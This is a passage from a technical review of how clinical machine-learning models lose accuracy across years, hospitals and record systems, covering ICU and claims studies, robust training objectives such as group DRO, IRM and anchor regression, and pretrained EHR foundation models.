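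The AUROC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29. Performance dropped sharply in 2008, when the Boston hospital changed its bedside software and heart rate moved from item 211 to item 220045. Each item number has its own column in the raw data, and a model trained before 2008 had learned how the values in column 211 relate to death. After the change, that column was empty and heart rate was in column 220045. The new column had been empty throughout the training data, so the model had learned nothing about it. The other bedside measurements moved to new columns at the same time.

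Nestor and colleagues then repeated the experiment using 68 clinical concepts that experts had created by merging the 181 raw items. The LSTM and GRU-D in the table are neural networks that process the hours in order, and GRU-D also has a built-in way to handle missing values.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, concepts | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
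| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The patients, their treatment and the training years are the same in both versions, so most of the forest's loss must come from how the data represent the measurements. This comparison is much stronger evidence of a cause than the date of the drop alone. The remaining loss of 0.06 could come from anything else that changed in those years.

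Models retrained on raw items recovered slowly. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of data from the new system, and the other models took longer. One likely reason is that patients recorded under the old item numbers still made up most of the training set. Automatic substitutes for the experts' work were less reliable. Matching item names to a standard medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM.

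The experts who defined the concepts could look at both systems, so the drop of 0.06 is what a hospital can achieve if it prepares carefully and has a finished mapping on the day it changes its software. If it learns of the new item numbers only when its model starts to fail, it should expect a drop closer to 0.29.

Most studies of MIMIC-III had assigned patients to training and test sets at random, which hides the drop in performance in later years. A test patient from 2010 then has training patients from 2009 and 2011, so the model has already learned the new item numbers. On raw items, the random forest scored 0.82 with a random split but averaged 0.76 when each test year came after the training years. With the clinical concepts, it scored 0.86 and 0.85. Its yearly scores on raw items also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

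In *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), an earlier paper on the same data, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues also compared ways of retraining. When they trained only on the previous year, performance fell mostly around the time of the software change, but the training set was much smaller. They also tested a forest without updating it. Trained on the clinical concepts of 1,982 patients from 2001–2002, it had an AUROC of 0.744 on patients from 2012. With only 220 training patients, it still reached 0.692.

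Predicting death in the ICU therefore seems to need little data. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness, alone gave an AUROC above 0.77 in the years when staff recorded it under the same item number. Harder tasks may depend on subtler patterns, and results on mortality may not show how well those patterns last.

### How often a year makes a difference

A software change at one hospital can't show how common such losses are. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) searched for them systematically in the claims of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes over the next three months: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure. They examined 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020, each covering one outcome in one year. They did not test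 every outcome in every year; for example, they tested new diagnoses only from 2017.

For each task they trained one logistic regression on last year's data and one on this year's, and tested both on held-out patients from this year. They counted a shift if the newer model had a significantly higher AUROC, by more than 0.01. (Guo and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison for four outcomes in MIMIC-IV.)

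By this standard, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted, and 62 of them were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care. Before 2020, 32 of the 36 shifts involved laboratory results. For most outcomes in most years, a year-old model ranked patients about as well as a new one. These results provide little evidence about calibration or about models that hospitals leave unchanged for five years.

Ji and colleagues also looked for the more familiar shift gap, which compares only the old model's scores in the two years. This method found 72 shifts, but only 37 of them were among the 98 found by comparison with a retrained model. For predicting colonoscopies in 2020, the old model's AUROC had risen since 2019, yet a model trained on 2020 data was clearly better. For an abnormal blood-clotting test, the old model's score had fallen, but retraining didn't help, so the patients had probably become harder to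 predict.

Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of the tasks had some subgroup affected by a shift, but this figure needs more caution. Their algorithm trains a decision tree to find the patients for whom the old model has the larger error, and the tree can use the outcome as well as the inputs. Suppose groups A and B both have a true risk of 10%. Because of chance differences in the training data, the old model gives them risks of 11% and 9%, and the new model gives them 9% and 11%, so neither model is better. But if we look only at the A patients without the outcome and the B patients with it, the old model ranks every pair wrongly and the new model ranks every pair correctly. Such a subgroup can appear in fresh data even if nothing has changed between the years.

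In the data Ji and colleagues studied, most laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula called MDRD before 2018, then switched to one called CKD-EPI, which had a different code. A model trained to predict a low MDRD result could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys and still be marked wrong, because the low result was recorded under the CKD-EPI code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six kidney codes into one outcome, the models from 2017 and 2018 both had an AUROC of about 0.91 in 2018. This resembles the heart rate problem in Boston, except that here the code for the outcome changed.

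Merging codes can't correct for a change in medical practice. In 2019, the share of patients with heart failure who received an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, while the share among all patients fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Medicare, which had stopped paying for such consultations and covers many patients with heart failure. In 2020, claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for the diabetes drug metformin rose, which suggests that patients were still ill but saw their doctors less often. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on timing and background knowledge. The researchers could test their explanation by undoing the change only for the kidney codes, and doing so eliminated the loss in performance.

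### Diagnosing COVID-19 from blood tests

During the pandemic, many teams trained models to detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests and evaluated them on random splits. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (2022), Roland, Böck and colleagues used data from a hospital in Linz, Austria, to measure how misleading these evaluations were. They added patients from 2019, who were certain to be negative, and evaluated the same kinds of model in three ways. The figures are for boosted trees.

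| Test patients | Training patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from 2019 and 2020 | The rest of both years | 0.963 |
| Random sample from 2020 | 2019 and the rest of 2020 | 0.917 |
| November and December 2020 | 2019 to October 2020 | 0.814 |

The first drop mostly reflects a difference between the patient groups rather than decay. Almost all the patients in the first test were from 2019, and a model can do well on them by recognizing typical pre-pandemic blood samples. The 2020 patients had all been tested for COVID-19, often because a doctor suspected it, so those with and without the disease were more alike.

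The second drop, of 0.103, does involve time, but it may overstate time's effect. Only 291 positive cases came before November, compared with 785 in the last two months. A random split therefore provides about 620 positive cases for training, while the split by date provides about 230. Some of the drop could be due to training on fewer positive cases. Separating the two effects would require a random split with as few positive training cases as the split by date.

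Roland and colleagues also simulated a hospital that regularly updates its model. For example, they trained the model on data through October, tested it on November's patients and then applied it to December's. In most months, the model's AUROC was higher in the test than in the following month. Even a recent test on real patients can be out of date when a disease and the testing policy are changing quickly.

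### Moving between intensive care databases

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, studied how models transfer between hospitals, using four harmonized ICU databases: MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States, AUMCdb from the Netherlands and HiRID from Switzerland. They trained neural networks to predict death in the ICU, and the onset of acute kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours.

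Models trained on one database usually did worse on the others. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on the Dutch data and tested on eICU. Training on several databases helped. The table compares models trained on the test database with models trained on the other three.

| Task | Test database | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
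| Death | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 |

Models trained on three databases often matched the best model trained on a single database, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a new hospital doesn't know in advance which single database would suit it best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk. Among stays eligible for the mortality task, 15.8% of the Dutch patients died, compared with 5.5% of those in eICU, so a model trained on a mixture of databases can learn an average risk that is wrong for a particular hospital.

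Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also reporting the performance of a locally trained model. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, where a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824. Sepsis is easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, so the eICU model's AUROC did not fall there even though it was well below the local model's. A hospital that tests a vendor's model on its own patients could be similarly misled if it has no local model for comparison.

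Simpler models may transfer better between hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compares a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, reports that logistic regression and additive models transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which tended to overfit local patterns. In TableShift, by contrast, no method consistently beat tuned trees on OOD data. The results may differ because most TableShift tasks split a single data source, while two hospitals also differ in how they collect each variable. A flexible model has more ways to fit such local details.

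### The search for an unfamiliar hospital

Within eICU, models seem to lose much less performance when moved to a new hospital. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018), Johnson, Pollard and Naumann found that a single model trained on many eICU hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with models retrained on each hospital's own data. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues divided eICU by US region and also found that ordinary models generalized well, which left little room for special methods to improve on them.

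Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care*, searched for eICU hospitals that were truly OOD. They used both trained models and simple rules to pick candidates, then compared models that had more or less access to data from those hospitals, since a hospital's own data should help if the hospital is truly different. Access to the data did not improve performance, and they suggest that harmonization and sampling may limit what this method can find.

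The average eICU hospital has only about 970 stays and 87 deaths. If a model's AUROC is near 0.85, an estimate from all of these stays has a standard error of about 0.026, so a loss of 0.03 at one hospital would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also suggest that with so many hospitals in the training data, at least one usually resembles the test hospital. The eICU hospitals also used the same telehealth service, and researchers received their records in a common format. A new eICU hospital is therefore a weaker test of robustness than a Dutch hospital is for a model trained in Boston.

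Researchers can also choose OOD databases based on their descriptions. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses ICU databases from three continents and treats three of the databases as truly OOD: one with children, one from China that includes only patients with a suspected infection, and one with unusually sparse records. The choice is reasonable, but researchers who test only on such databases decide in advance that the shift will be large.

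The outcome a model predicts also affects how well it works at a new hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models that predict whether a child in hospital will later be in intensive care or on an ordinary ward. The models had worked very well on patients from many institutions but did much worse at a single new hospital. The investigators then built models there with the same method and variables, and these performed very well, so the variables still contained the necessary information. The investigators think the outcome was the likely problem, because where a child is treated depends on free beds, nursing capacity and local protocols as well as on illness.

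Unlike the regrouping of codes in Boston, none of these comparisons isolates a cause. For example, 72% of patients in the Dutch database are surgical and 18.6% have recorded kidney injury, while in eICU 79% are medical and 37.9% have recorded kidney injury. Rockenschaub and colleagues can't tell whether the difference in rates reflects the patients or the quality of the data. Although researchers can translate one hospital's codes into another's, they can't repeat the same patients' treatment at the other hospital.

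### Codes that include their own categories

Grouping items by hand requires experts and has to be redone for every new record system. Standard codes for diagnoses and drugs already belong to hierarchies, and *SMI* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these to give related codes similar representations. The code E11.2, for type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, sits below type 2 diabetes, which sits below diabetes with complications and endocrine disease. A language model converts the description at each level into a vector, and the sum of these vectors represents the code. If one hospital records E11.2 and another records a different code for type 2 diabetes, the two sums share most of their terms.

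Song and colleagues tested the method on 24,179 patients from the ten largest eICU hospitals. For each hospital k, they trained a model of the probability distribution p_k of its patients' vectors, and then measured how much less probable the patients of another hospital t were under it:

Δ = average log p_k (patients of k) − average log p_k (patients of t)

The gap between hospitals averaged 50.77 with the hierarchical vectors and 74.06 with vectors from BioBERT, a medical language model that encodes only each code's own description. By this measure, the hospitals look more alike with the hierarchical vectors.

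This is a gap in likelihood, and it doesn't measure how well a model predicts anything at another hospital. A method that gave every patient the same vector would have no gap but would be useless. Song and colleagues report better predictions only within MIMIC-IV, where the AUROC for death within 90 days of discharge reached 0.880, against 0.861 for BioBERT. To show that the smaller gap makes models more robust, they would have to train a predictor at some eICU hospitals and test it at others. The method also requires standard codes, so it can't use a local number such as item 211 until someone maps it to a concept.

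### Forecasting vital signs

The models discussed so far predict one event. A forecasting model predicts a patient's next vital signs from the earlier ones and from the drugs that staff give, so it is directly sensitive to local treatment. In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) tested such models on MIMIC-IV patients with circulatory disease. They divided the patients by age, diagnosis, period and drug dose to create several kinds of shift, then trained on one group and tested on the others. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over nine vital signs. The first row is for a rule that repeats the last value. PatchTST is a general forecasting network, and Causal Transformer is designed to estimate treatment effects.

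| Model | ID | Other ages | Other diagnoses | Other periods | Other vasopressor doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 10.57 | 10.86 | 11.07 | 10.86 | 10.83 |
| PatchTST | 8.93 | 9.68 | 9.18 | 8.92 | 12.15 |
| Causal Transformer | 9.08 | 9.72 | 9.30 | 9.05 | 10.45 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 8.26 | 8.15 | 9.42 |

PatchTST performed no worse when the period changed. The periods run from 2008 to 2019, and the hospital used the same bedside software throughout, which fits the evidence from MIMIC-III that the change of software did more harm than the passage of time. After a change in the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), PatchTST predicted less accurately than a baseline that repeats the last value. Doctors give more of these drugs when pressure is falling, so a model can learn that a high dose goes with low pressure, but that relation depends on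 how the hospital doses them.

Xu and colleagues propose PhysioWorld, a model that restricts the direction of each drug's effect to the one known from pharmacology, for example that a vasopressor raises blood pressure, and learns only the size of the effect from data. When they reversed all the directions, the model did worse than with no rules, so the benefit comes from the medical knowledge. However, the dose groups are the lowest and highest quarters of treated patients, and two hospitals would rarely differ that much.

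Xu and colleagues repeated the test for sedative doses in five groups of patients, including some whose records came from the older Boston software and surgical patients in Seoul. PhysioWorld beat the best competing method in each group, though its lead over a simpler way of applying the same rules was often within the margin of error. The researchers used the same list of drug effects for every group but trained and tested the models within each group, so the results don't show how a model trained in Boston would perform in Seoul.

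Forecasting several steps ahead adds a further risk. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so the model can drift away from its training data even within the same hospital. Over eight steps, PatchTST's error grew by 30%, from 8.89 to 11.58, and PhysioWorld's by 21%, from 8.52 to 10.28. The error from repeating the last value grew by 19% over the same steps, so much of this growth comes from the longer horizon. Errors clearly compounded in a network trained with invariant risk minimization, whose error rose from 9.39 to 24.85. PatchTST's forecasts also moved towards the average patient, and at the eighth step they varied only 63% as much between patients as the real values did. Xu and colleagues ran this test on in-distribution patients, so it remains unknown how fast errors grow when the forecast starts at an unfamiliar hospital.

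## Experiments on training methods meant to be robust

Researchers have tried two main ways to train models that stay accurate at a new hospital or in a later year. One changes the training objective to account for differences between the hospitals or years in the training data. The other pretrains a large model on many patients' records before fitting it to a particular task.

In these experiments, investigators keep the patients and the test the same and change only the training method. Any difference in performance therefore comes from the method, if they tuned every method with equal care. The result applies to the shift they tested, and a method that improves performance under one shift can worsen it under another.

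### Objectives that use several environments

Let R_e be a model's average loss in environment e, such as one hospital. ERM minimizes the average loss over all patients, whereas group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss in the worst training environment:

minimize max_e R_e

Risk extrapolation adds a penalty when the loss varies between environments, on the theory that a loss that varies among the training hospitals may vary even more beyond them:

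minimize mean(R_e) + β · variance(R_e)

Suppose a developer must choose between three models with these error rates, in percent:

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Mean | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 25 | 15.0 | 25 | 50.0 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 18 | 16.7 | 18 | 0.9 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 20 | 0 |

ERM selects A and group DRO selects B. Risk extrapolation selects A if the penalty weight β is below about 0.03, B if β is between 0.03 and 3.75, and C if β is higher. C makes more errors than B at every hospital, so a strong penalty can lead to the choice of a model that is worse everywhere. This is a danger with clinical data because some hospitals have patients whose outcomes are harder to predict.

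Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides the model into a representation h(x) and a final classifier w, which has to be optimal in every environment:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w, h), where w must minimize R_e(w, h) for every e

In the lactate example, a test order is strong evidence of illness at the selective hospital and none at the routine one. No single weight on the test order is optimal at both, so IRM should stop using it. The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so programs usually replace it with a penalty on the slope of the loss:

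minimize Σ_e ( R_e + λ · ‖∇_w R_e‖² )

If w is already optimal at a hospital, a small change to it does not reduce the loss there, and the slope is zero.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalizes differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features:

‖mean_e − mean_e′‖² + ‖covariance_e − covariance_e′‖²

Adversarial alignment trains a second network to identify the hospital from the features, while the main network learns to predict the outcome and to make the second network fail. Neither form of alignment needs outcomes, so developers can also apply both to unlabelled records from the hospital where they plan to use the model, an approach called unsupervised domain adaptation.

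Aligning feature distributions across databases miscalibrates predictions when outcome rates differ. In the data that Rockenschaub and colleagues used, for example, mortality was about 10 percentage points higher in the Dutch database than in eICU. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both, the average predicted risk would also be the same, so it would be wrong by at least 5 percentage points in one of the two databases.

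### US regions and chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with seven methods of this kind. On eICU, they used a recurrent network to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They trained it on patients in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested it on patients in the South. They trained the chest X-ray models on two US collections and tested them on PadChest, a collection from a hospital outside the United States. For comparison, they also trained a local model on data from each test environment.

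In the table, MLDG trains a model to generalize by repeatedly treating some training environments as if they were unseen. IGA aligns the gradients from different training environments. All figures are AUROCs.

| Task | Local model | ERM | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (eICU) | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.876 (MLDG) | 0.856 (group DRO) |
| Pneumonia on X-ray | 0.841 | 0.718 | 0.756 (CORAL) | 0.600 (MLDG) |
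| Eight X-ray findings, average | 0.894 | 0.862 | 0.857 (IRM) | 0.794 (IGA) |

On eICU, ERM did better in the South than the local model, so the region was hardly OOD. The local model probably scored lower because it had fewer patients to learn from (10,827 in the South, compared with 18,007 in the three training regions). When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the invariance penalties on this task, performance fell. A hospital that adopts such a method as a precaution may therefore lose accuracy if the shift doesn't occur.

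The pneumonia task has a large gap of 0.123, and CORAL recovered 0.038 of it. This gain is uncertain because ERM's score had a standard deviation of 0.053 over five repetitions. Every other method scored below ERM on the average of all eight findings.

### A planted shortcut

Because the eICU regions were so similar, Zhang and colleagues added an artificial shift. They copied the outcome into a new column, then flipped an average of 10% of its entries in the training regions and 90% in the South. A robust model should ignore this column, which on its own would have an AUROC of 0.90 in a region with 10% of entries flipped and 0.10 in the South.

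The models used the planted column. When the researchers chose the settings on held-out patients from the training regions, ERM scored 0.305 in the South, far worse than chance. IGA did best, with 0.400. ERM without the planted column scored between 0.87 and 0.88, so none of the methods came close to what a developer could have achieved by deleting the column.

The rule for choosing the settings mattered more than the training method. Zhang and colleagues had set aside a validation environment of hospitals with no recorded region. Half of the planted entries there were wrong, so the column was useless. Choosing the settings in that environment raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678, and IRM became the best method with 0.733. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had likewise found on images that the choice of settings can matter more than the algorithm. In practice, a developer would need a hospital where the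 misleading relation is already weaker, and might not know which relation is misleading.

Using the column also hurt performance much less when the column was less reliable in training. With 30% of its entries wrong on average, ERM scored 0.694 and the best method 0.726. With 50% wrong, ERM scored 0.865 and the choice of method made almost no difference. The robust methods therefore helped mainly when the shortcut was strong enough to make ERM fail badly.

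More varied training data also helped both ERM and robust training. In another version, the researchers added outcome-related noise to each patient's admission weight and reversed the noise's relation to the outcome in the South. When the three training regions were fairly similar, ERM scored 0.388 and the best robust method scored 0.440. When the regions differed more and one had no relation between the noise and the outcome, the scores rose to 0.556 and 0.655.

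A third version removed patients selectively, so that sex predicted death in opposite directions in the Midwest and the South. Among the remaining patients, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died in the Midwest, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. With sex as an input, ERM had an AUROC of 0.652 and the best robust method 0.657. Without it, ERM reached 0.766. A developer who suspected the problem could therefore improve performance far more by leaving out sex than by switching to a robust method.

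These experiments reliably show that the planted relation causes the failure, because the researchers controlled it. They are less informative about real hospitals, where many weaker relations change at once. A local model trained in the South scored 0.963 by using the planted column in reverse, so the best model for one hospital may perform very poorly at another.

### Later years at the same hospital

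Years can also serve as environments. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) divided MIMIC-IV into its four three-year periods, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. Four hours after a patient's admission to intensive care, neural networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, the start of invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

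The shift varied by outcome and was largest for sepsis, where the AUROC of a model trained on 2008–2010 data fell by 0.090 by the last period. In a hypothetical example of the effect on patients, patients in 11 of 100 admissions develop sepsis, and the model raises an alarm if the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

| Training method and years | Test years | Missed, of 11 with sepsis | False alarms, of 89 without |
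|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| ERM, 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| ERM, 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial alignment, 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| ERM, 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

On later patients, the old model misses one more septic patient and raises seven more false alarms than it did in its own period. For adversarial alignment, the researchers added 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 to the training data. The resulting model finds two more septic patients than the old model and raises four fewer false alarms. Nearly all of this improvement came from having newer and more data, since ERM trained on the same years does almost as well, and alignment itself prevented one false alarm.

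Guo and colleagues tested group DRO, IRM and three forms of alignment. The methods differed only slightly from ERM trained on the same years, some doing better and some worse. Tuning the strength of each method's penalty tended to give values so small that the method was almost the same as ERM. Stronger penalties didn't improve performance.

There was still room for improvement on some tasks, where ERM trained on 2008–2016 was clearly worse than a model trained on 2017–2019, by up to 0.071 in AUROC. Three earlier periods may be too few to show which relations will last. The changes after 2016 may also have been unlike the earlier ones, in which case a method that learns from past variation can't anticipate them.

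### Databases with larger differences

The comparison by Rockenschaub and colleagues is a better test of the same idea, because their models did lose accuracy when moved between databases. They also tried five robust methods in the tests that left out one database at a time, and none was consistently better than ERM over the 12 combinations of task and database. The AUROCs for kidney injury show how misleading a single test can be:

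| Unseen database | ERM | Risk extrapolation | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| eICU (US) | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC-IV (US) | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

On the Swiss data, risk extrapolation gained 7.1 points over ERM, half of the difference between ERM and a local model, which scored 0.826. But the same method lost between 5 and 15 points on each of the other databases, and a hospital cannot know beforehand whether the method would help or hurt there.

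Group DRO was the safest choice, since it was never significantly worse than ERM and was significantly better in two of the 12 comparisons. However, the threshold for significance was a lenient 0.1, so about one of the 12 differences would be expected to be significant by chance. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that three training databases may be too few for these methods to identify stable relations. They also point out that ERM improves as the number of hospitals grows, so the methods may help only when that number is in some middle range.

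*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* reports a rarer positive result, from 400,000 patients in nine databases. Anchor regression penalizes a model for being wrong on average at particular hospitals. If a residual is the true value minus the prediction, and hospital e has n_e observations, the objective can be written as

minimize Σ_e n_e · ( variance of residuals at e + γ · (mean residual at e)² )

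With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 4, a mean residual of 0.1 is penalized as much as one of 0.2 is in ordinary least squares. For linear models, the method is guaranteed to protect against shifts that resemble those between the training hospitals but are larger, and γ determines how much larger. The researchers also built a version for boosted trees, which has no such guarantee.

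When the boosted version predicted creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, it reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four unseen databases and 3% on the children's hospital in Zhejiang. These gains depend on a good value of γ, which is difficult to find without outcomes from the new hospital. Choosing γ by holding out each training database in turn usually led to a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual databases.

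The researchers also expressed the results as the number of local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. On some databases, anchor methods roughly doubled that number, so a 1% reduction in error can be worth more than it seems. But the children's hospital, which had the largest percentage gain, would need fewer than 100 local patients to match the imported model, so it had the least reason to import one.

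### How a model learns from coded records

Researchers also pretrain models on the histories of millions of patients, hoping that the models will represent a patient in a way that depends less on the practices of one hospital or one year. Pretraining needs no list of environments and doesn't explicitly penalize differences between them.

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) tested this on records from Stanford. Their method treats a patient's history as a sequence of days, each with a set of codes for diagnoses, laboratory tests, drugs and procedures. Like Song and colleagues' method, it also uses the broader categories that each code belongs to.

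The network represents each code as a vector and averages the vectors for a day. It then adds the patient's age and the time since the previous recorded day. From the sequence so far, it computes a summary of the patient, a vector h of 800 numbers. It uses h to predict which codes will appear on the next recorded day. For a code c with its own vector v_c,

p(code c on the next day) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v_c · h))

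If v_c · h is 2, for example, the predicted probability is 88%. Training raises the probability for codes that appear and lowers it for codes that don't. The codes in the record serve as the labels, so nobody has to label outcomes, and the network can learn from patients who were never in intensive care or never had the outcome of interest.

Next, the researchers fixed the network's weights, computed h for patients in a particular task, and trained an ordinary logistic regression to predict the outcome from the 800 numbers in h. Other teams use masked pretraining, in which the network fills in codes that the researchers have hidden, and many adjust all the weights for the final task instead of fixing them.

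### Does pretraining slow the loss over time?

Guo and colleagues trained the final models on Stanford admissions from 2009–2012 and tested them on patients up to 2021. The baseline was a logistic regression whose inputs indicated which codes appeared in a patient's record and when. Its ranking performance fell mainly on two of the four outcomes, a hospital stay of at least seven days and transfer to intensive care. The table shows how much AUROC fell relative to 2009–2012.

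| Outcome | Later period | Pretrained model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Average of both later periods | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The pretrained model also had a higher AUROC than the baseline on every outcome except readmission, in both the early and later years. Calibration was mixed, so a hospital that uses the predicted probabilities directly can't assume they stay accurate.

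The pretrained model differs from the baseline in more than pretraining. It is a neural network that reads a sequence, and it receives the broader categories as well as the original codes, whereas the baseline apparently used only the codes. The broader categories could help when a specific code goes out of use. The researchers also trained the same kind of network directly on each outcome, without pretraining. The pretrained version ranked patients as well or better on all four outcomes, which is better evidence that pretraining itself helps than the comparison with the baseline. However, its calibration in 2017–2021 was worse for long stays and deaths.

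Performance also improved when the pretraining data grew from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. But the smallest set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, while the test patients came from 2020 and 2021. The larger sets were therefore also more recent, which may explain some of the improvement. As in the sepsis experiment on MIMIC-IV, a gain from more recent data can be mistaken for a gain from a more robust method.

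### One pretrained model for several hospitals

A model that stays accurate over time at Stanford may still fail at other hospitals. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested a publicly available model, pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients, on data from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and from MIMIC-IV. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a logistic regression on local outcomes for each of eight tasks, including death, readmission and five abnormal laboratory results. They compared this approach with boosted trees trained entirely on local data.

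| Model | Average AUROC, Toronto | Average AUROC, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Local boosted trees | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, further pretrained on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the further pretrained model's advantage was statistically significant. The unchanged Stanford model's average lead in Toronto also depends heavily on one rare outcome, severe hyponatremia (low blood sodium). Only 92 of 37,960 patients there developed it, and about 14 of them would be in the test set. On this task, the boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.783 and the unchanged model 0.925. Without this task, the unchanged model's average lead shrinks from about 0.027 to 0.011.

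The local trees were better than the Stanford model at predicting long stays, which are common, at both hospitals, even after the model was pretrained further. Trees trained on thousands of examples have less to gain from another hospital's patients. With few examples, the Stanford model was better, and after further pretraining it needed 128 labelled patients per task to match the average performance of trees trained on all the local data.

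The Stanford model did this even though its vocabulary lacked many local codes. It processed 50.9% fewer coded events than a locally pretrained model in Toronto and 30.9% fewer in Boston. So a pretrained model can tolerate missing codes better than the models that failed when the Boston hospital changed its item numbers, at least if a local logistic regression is trained on its output.

The benefit of pretraining depended on which hospital's data were used. Guo and colleagues also pretrained a model in Toronto and applied it in Boston, where its average AUROC over the eight tasks was about 0.78, below that of the local trees. A model pretrained on MIMIC-IV only roughly equalled the trees in Toronto. The Stanford data cover more patients than either of these datasets and include a children's hospital as well as adult care, so the target populations differed less from that model's pretraining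 data. This agrees with the evidence from images that the content of the pretraining data matters as well as its quantity.

### Larger models and more data

Later work has used larger models and more patients. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compares boosted trees and two language models with models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the Stanford model. The average published AUROCs on seven outcomes in US patients (six cancers and acute coronary syndrome) are as follows.

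| Model | Parameters | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 (general language model) | 3 billion | 0.856 |
| Record model | 160 million | 0.889 |
| Record model | 1 billion | 0.903 |
| Record model | 2.4 billion | 0.911 |

Even the smallest record model did better than a language model about 19 times its size, so pretraining on coded histories helped more here than having more parameters. BioMedLM, a language model trained on medical text, averaged only 0.719. Both language models are very small by present standards, so the result doesn't show how current ones would perform. The models were also compared within one population, which doesn't show how much worse each would do at an unfamiliar hospital.

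*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a model pretrained on several intensive care databases and then fitted to a different one. It predicted mortality better than models without pretraining, especially when fewer than 5,000 patients were available for the final training. Like the Toronto experiment, this tests how well a representation transfers when outcome data from the new site are available for training.

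*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2025) introduces ICareFM, a model trained on a larger harmonized collection. According to the anchor regression study, which uses data from the same project, ICareFM performed about as well on unseen databases as a model trained on several thousand local patients. Quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data, so the equivalent number of local patients grows with roughly the square root of the number of external patients. At that rate, matching a model trained on ten times as many local patients would take about 100 times as much external data.

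The anchor regression study found values of a similar size for boosted trees. On five of the six main databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it gives little reason to think that a large pretrained network is far more robust on unseen intensive care data than simpler models trained on data from the same hospitals.

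### A practice-invariant objective

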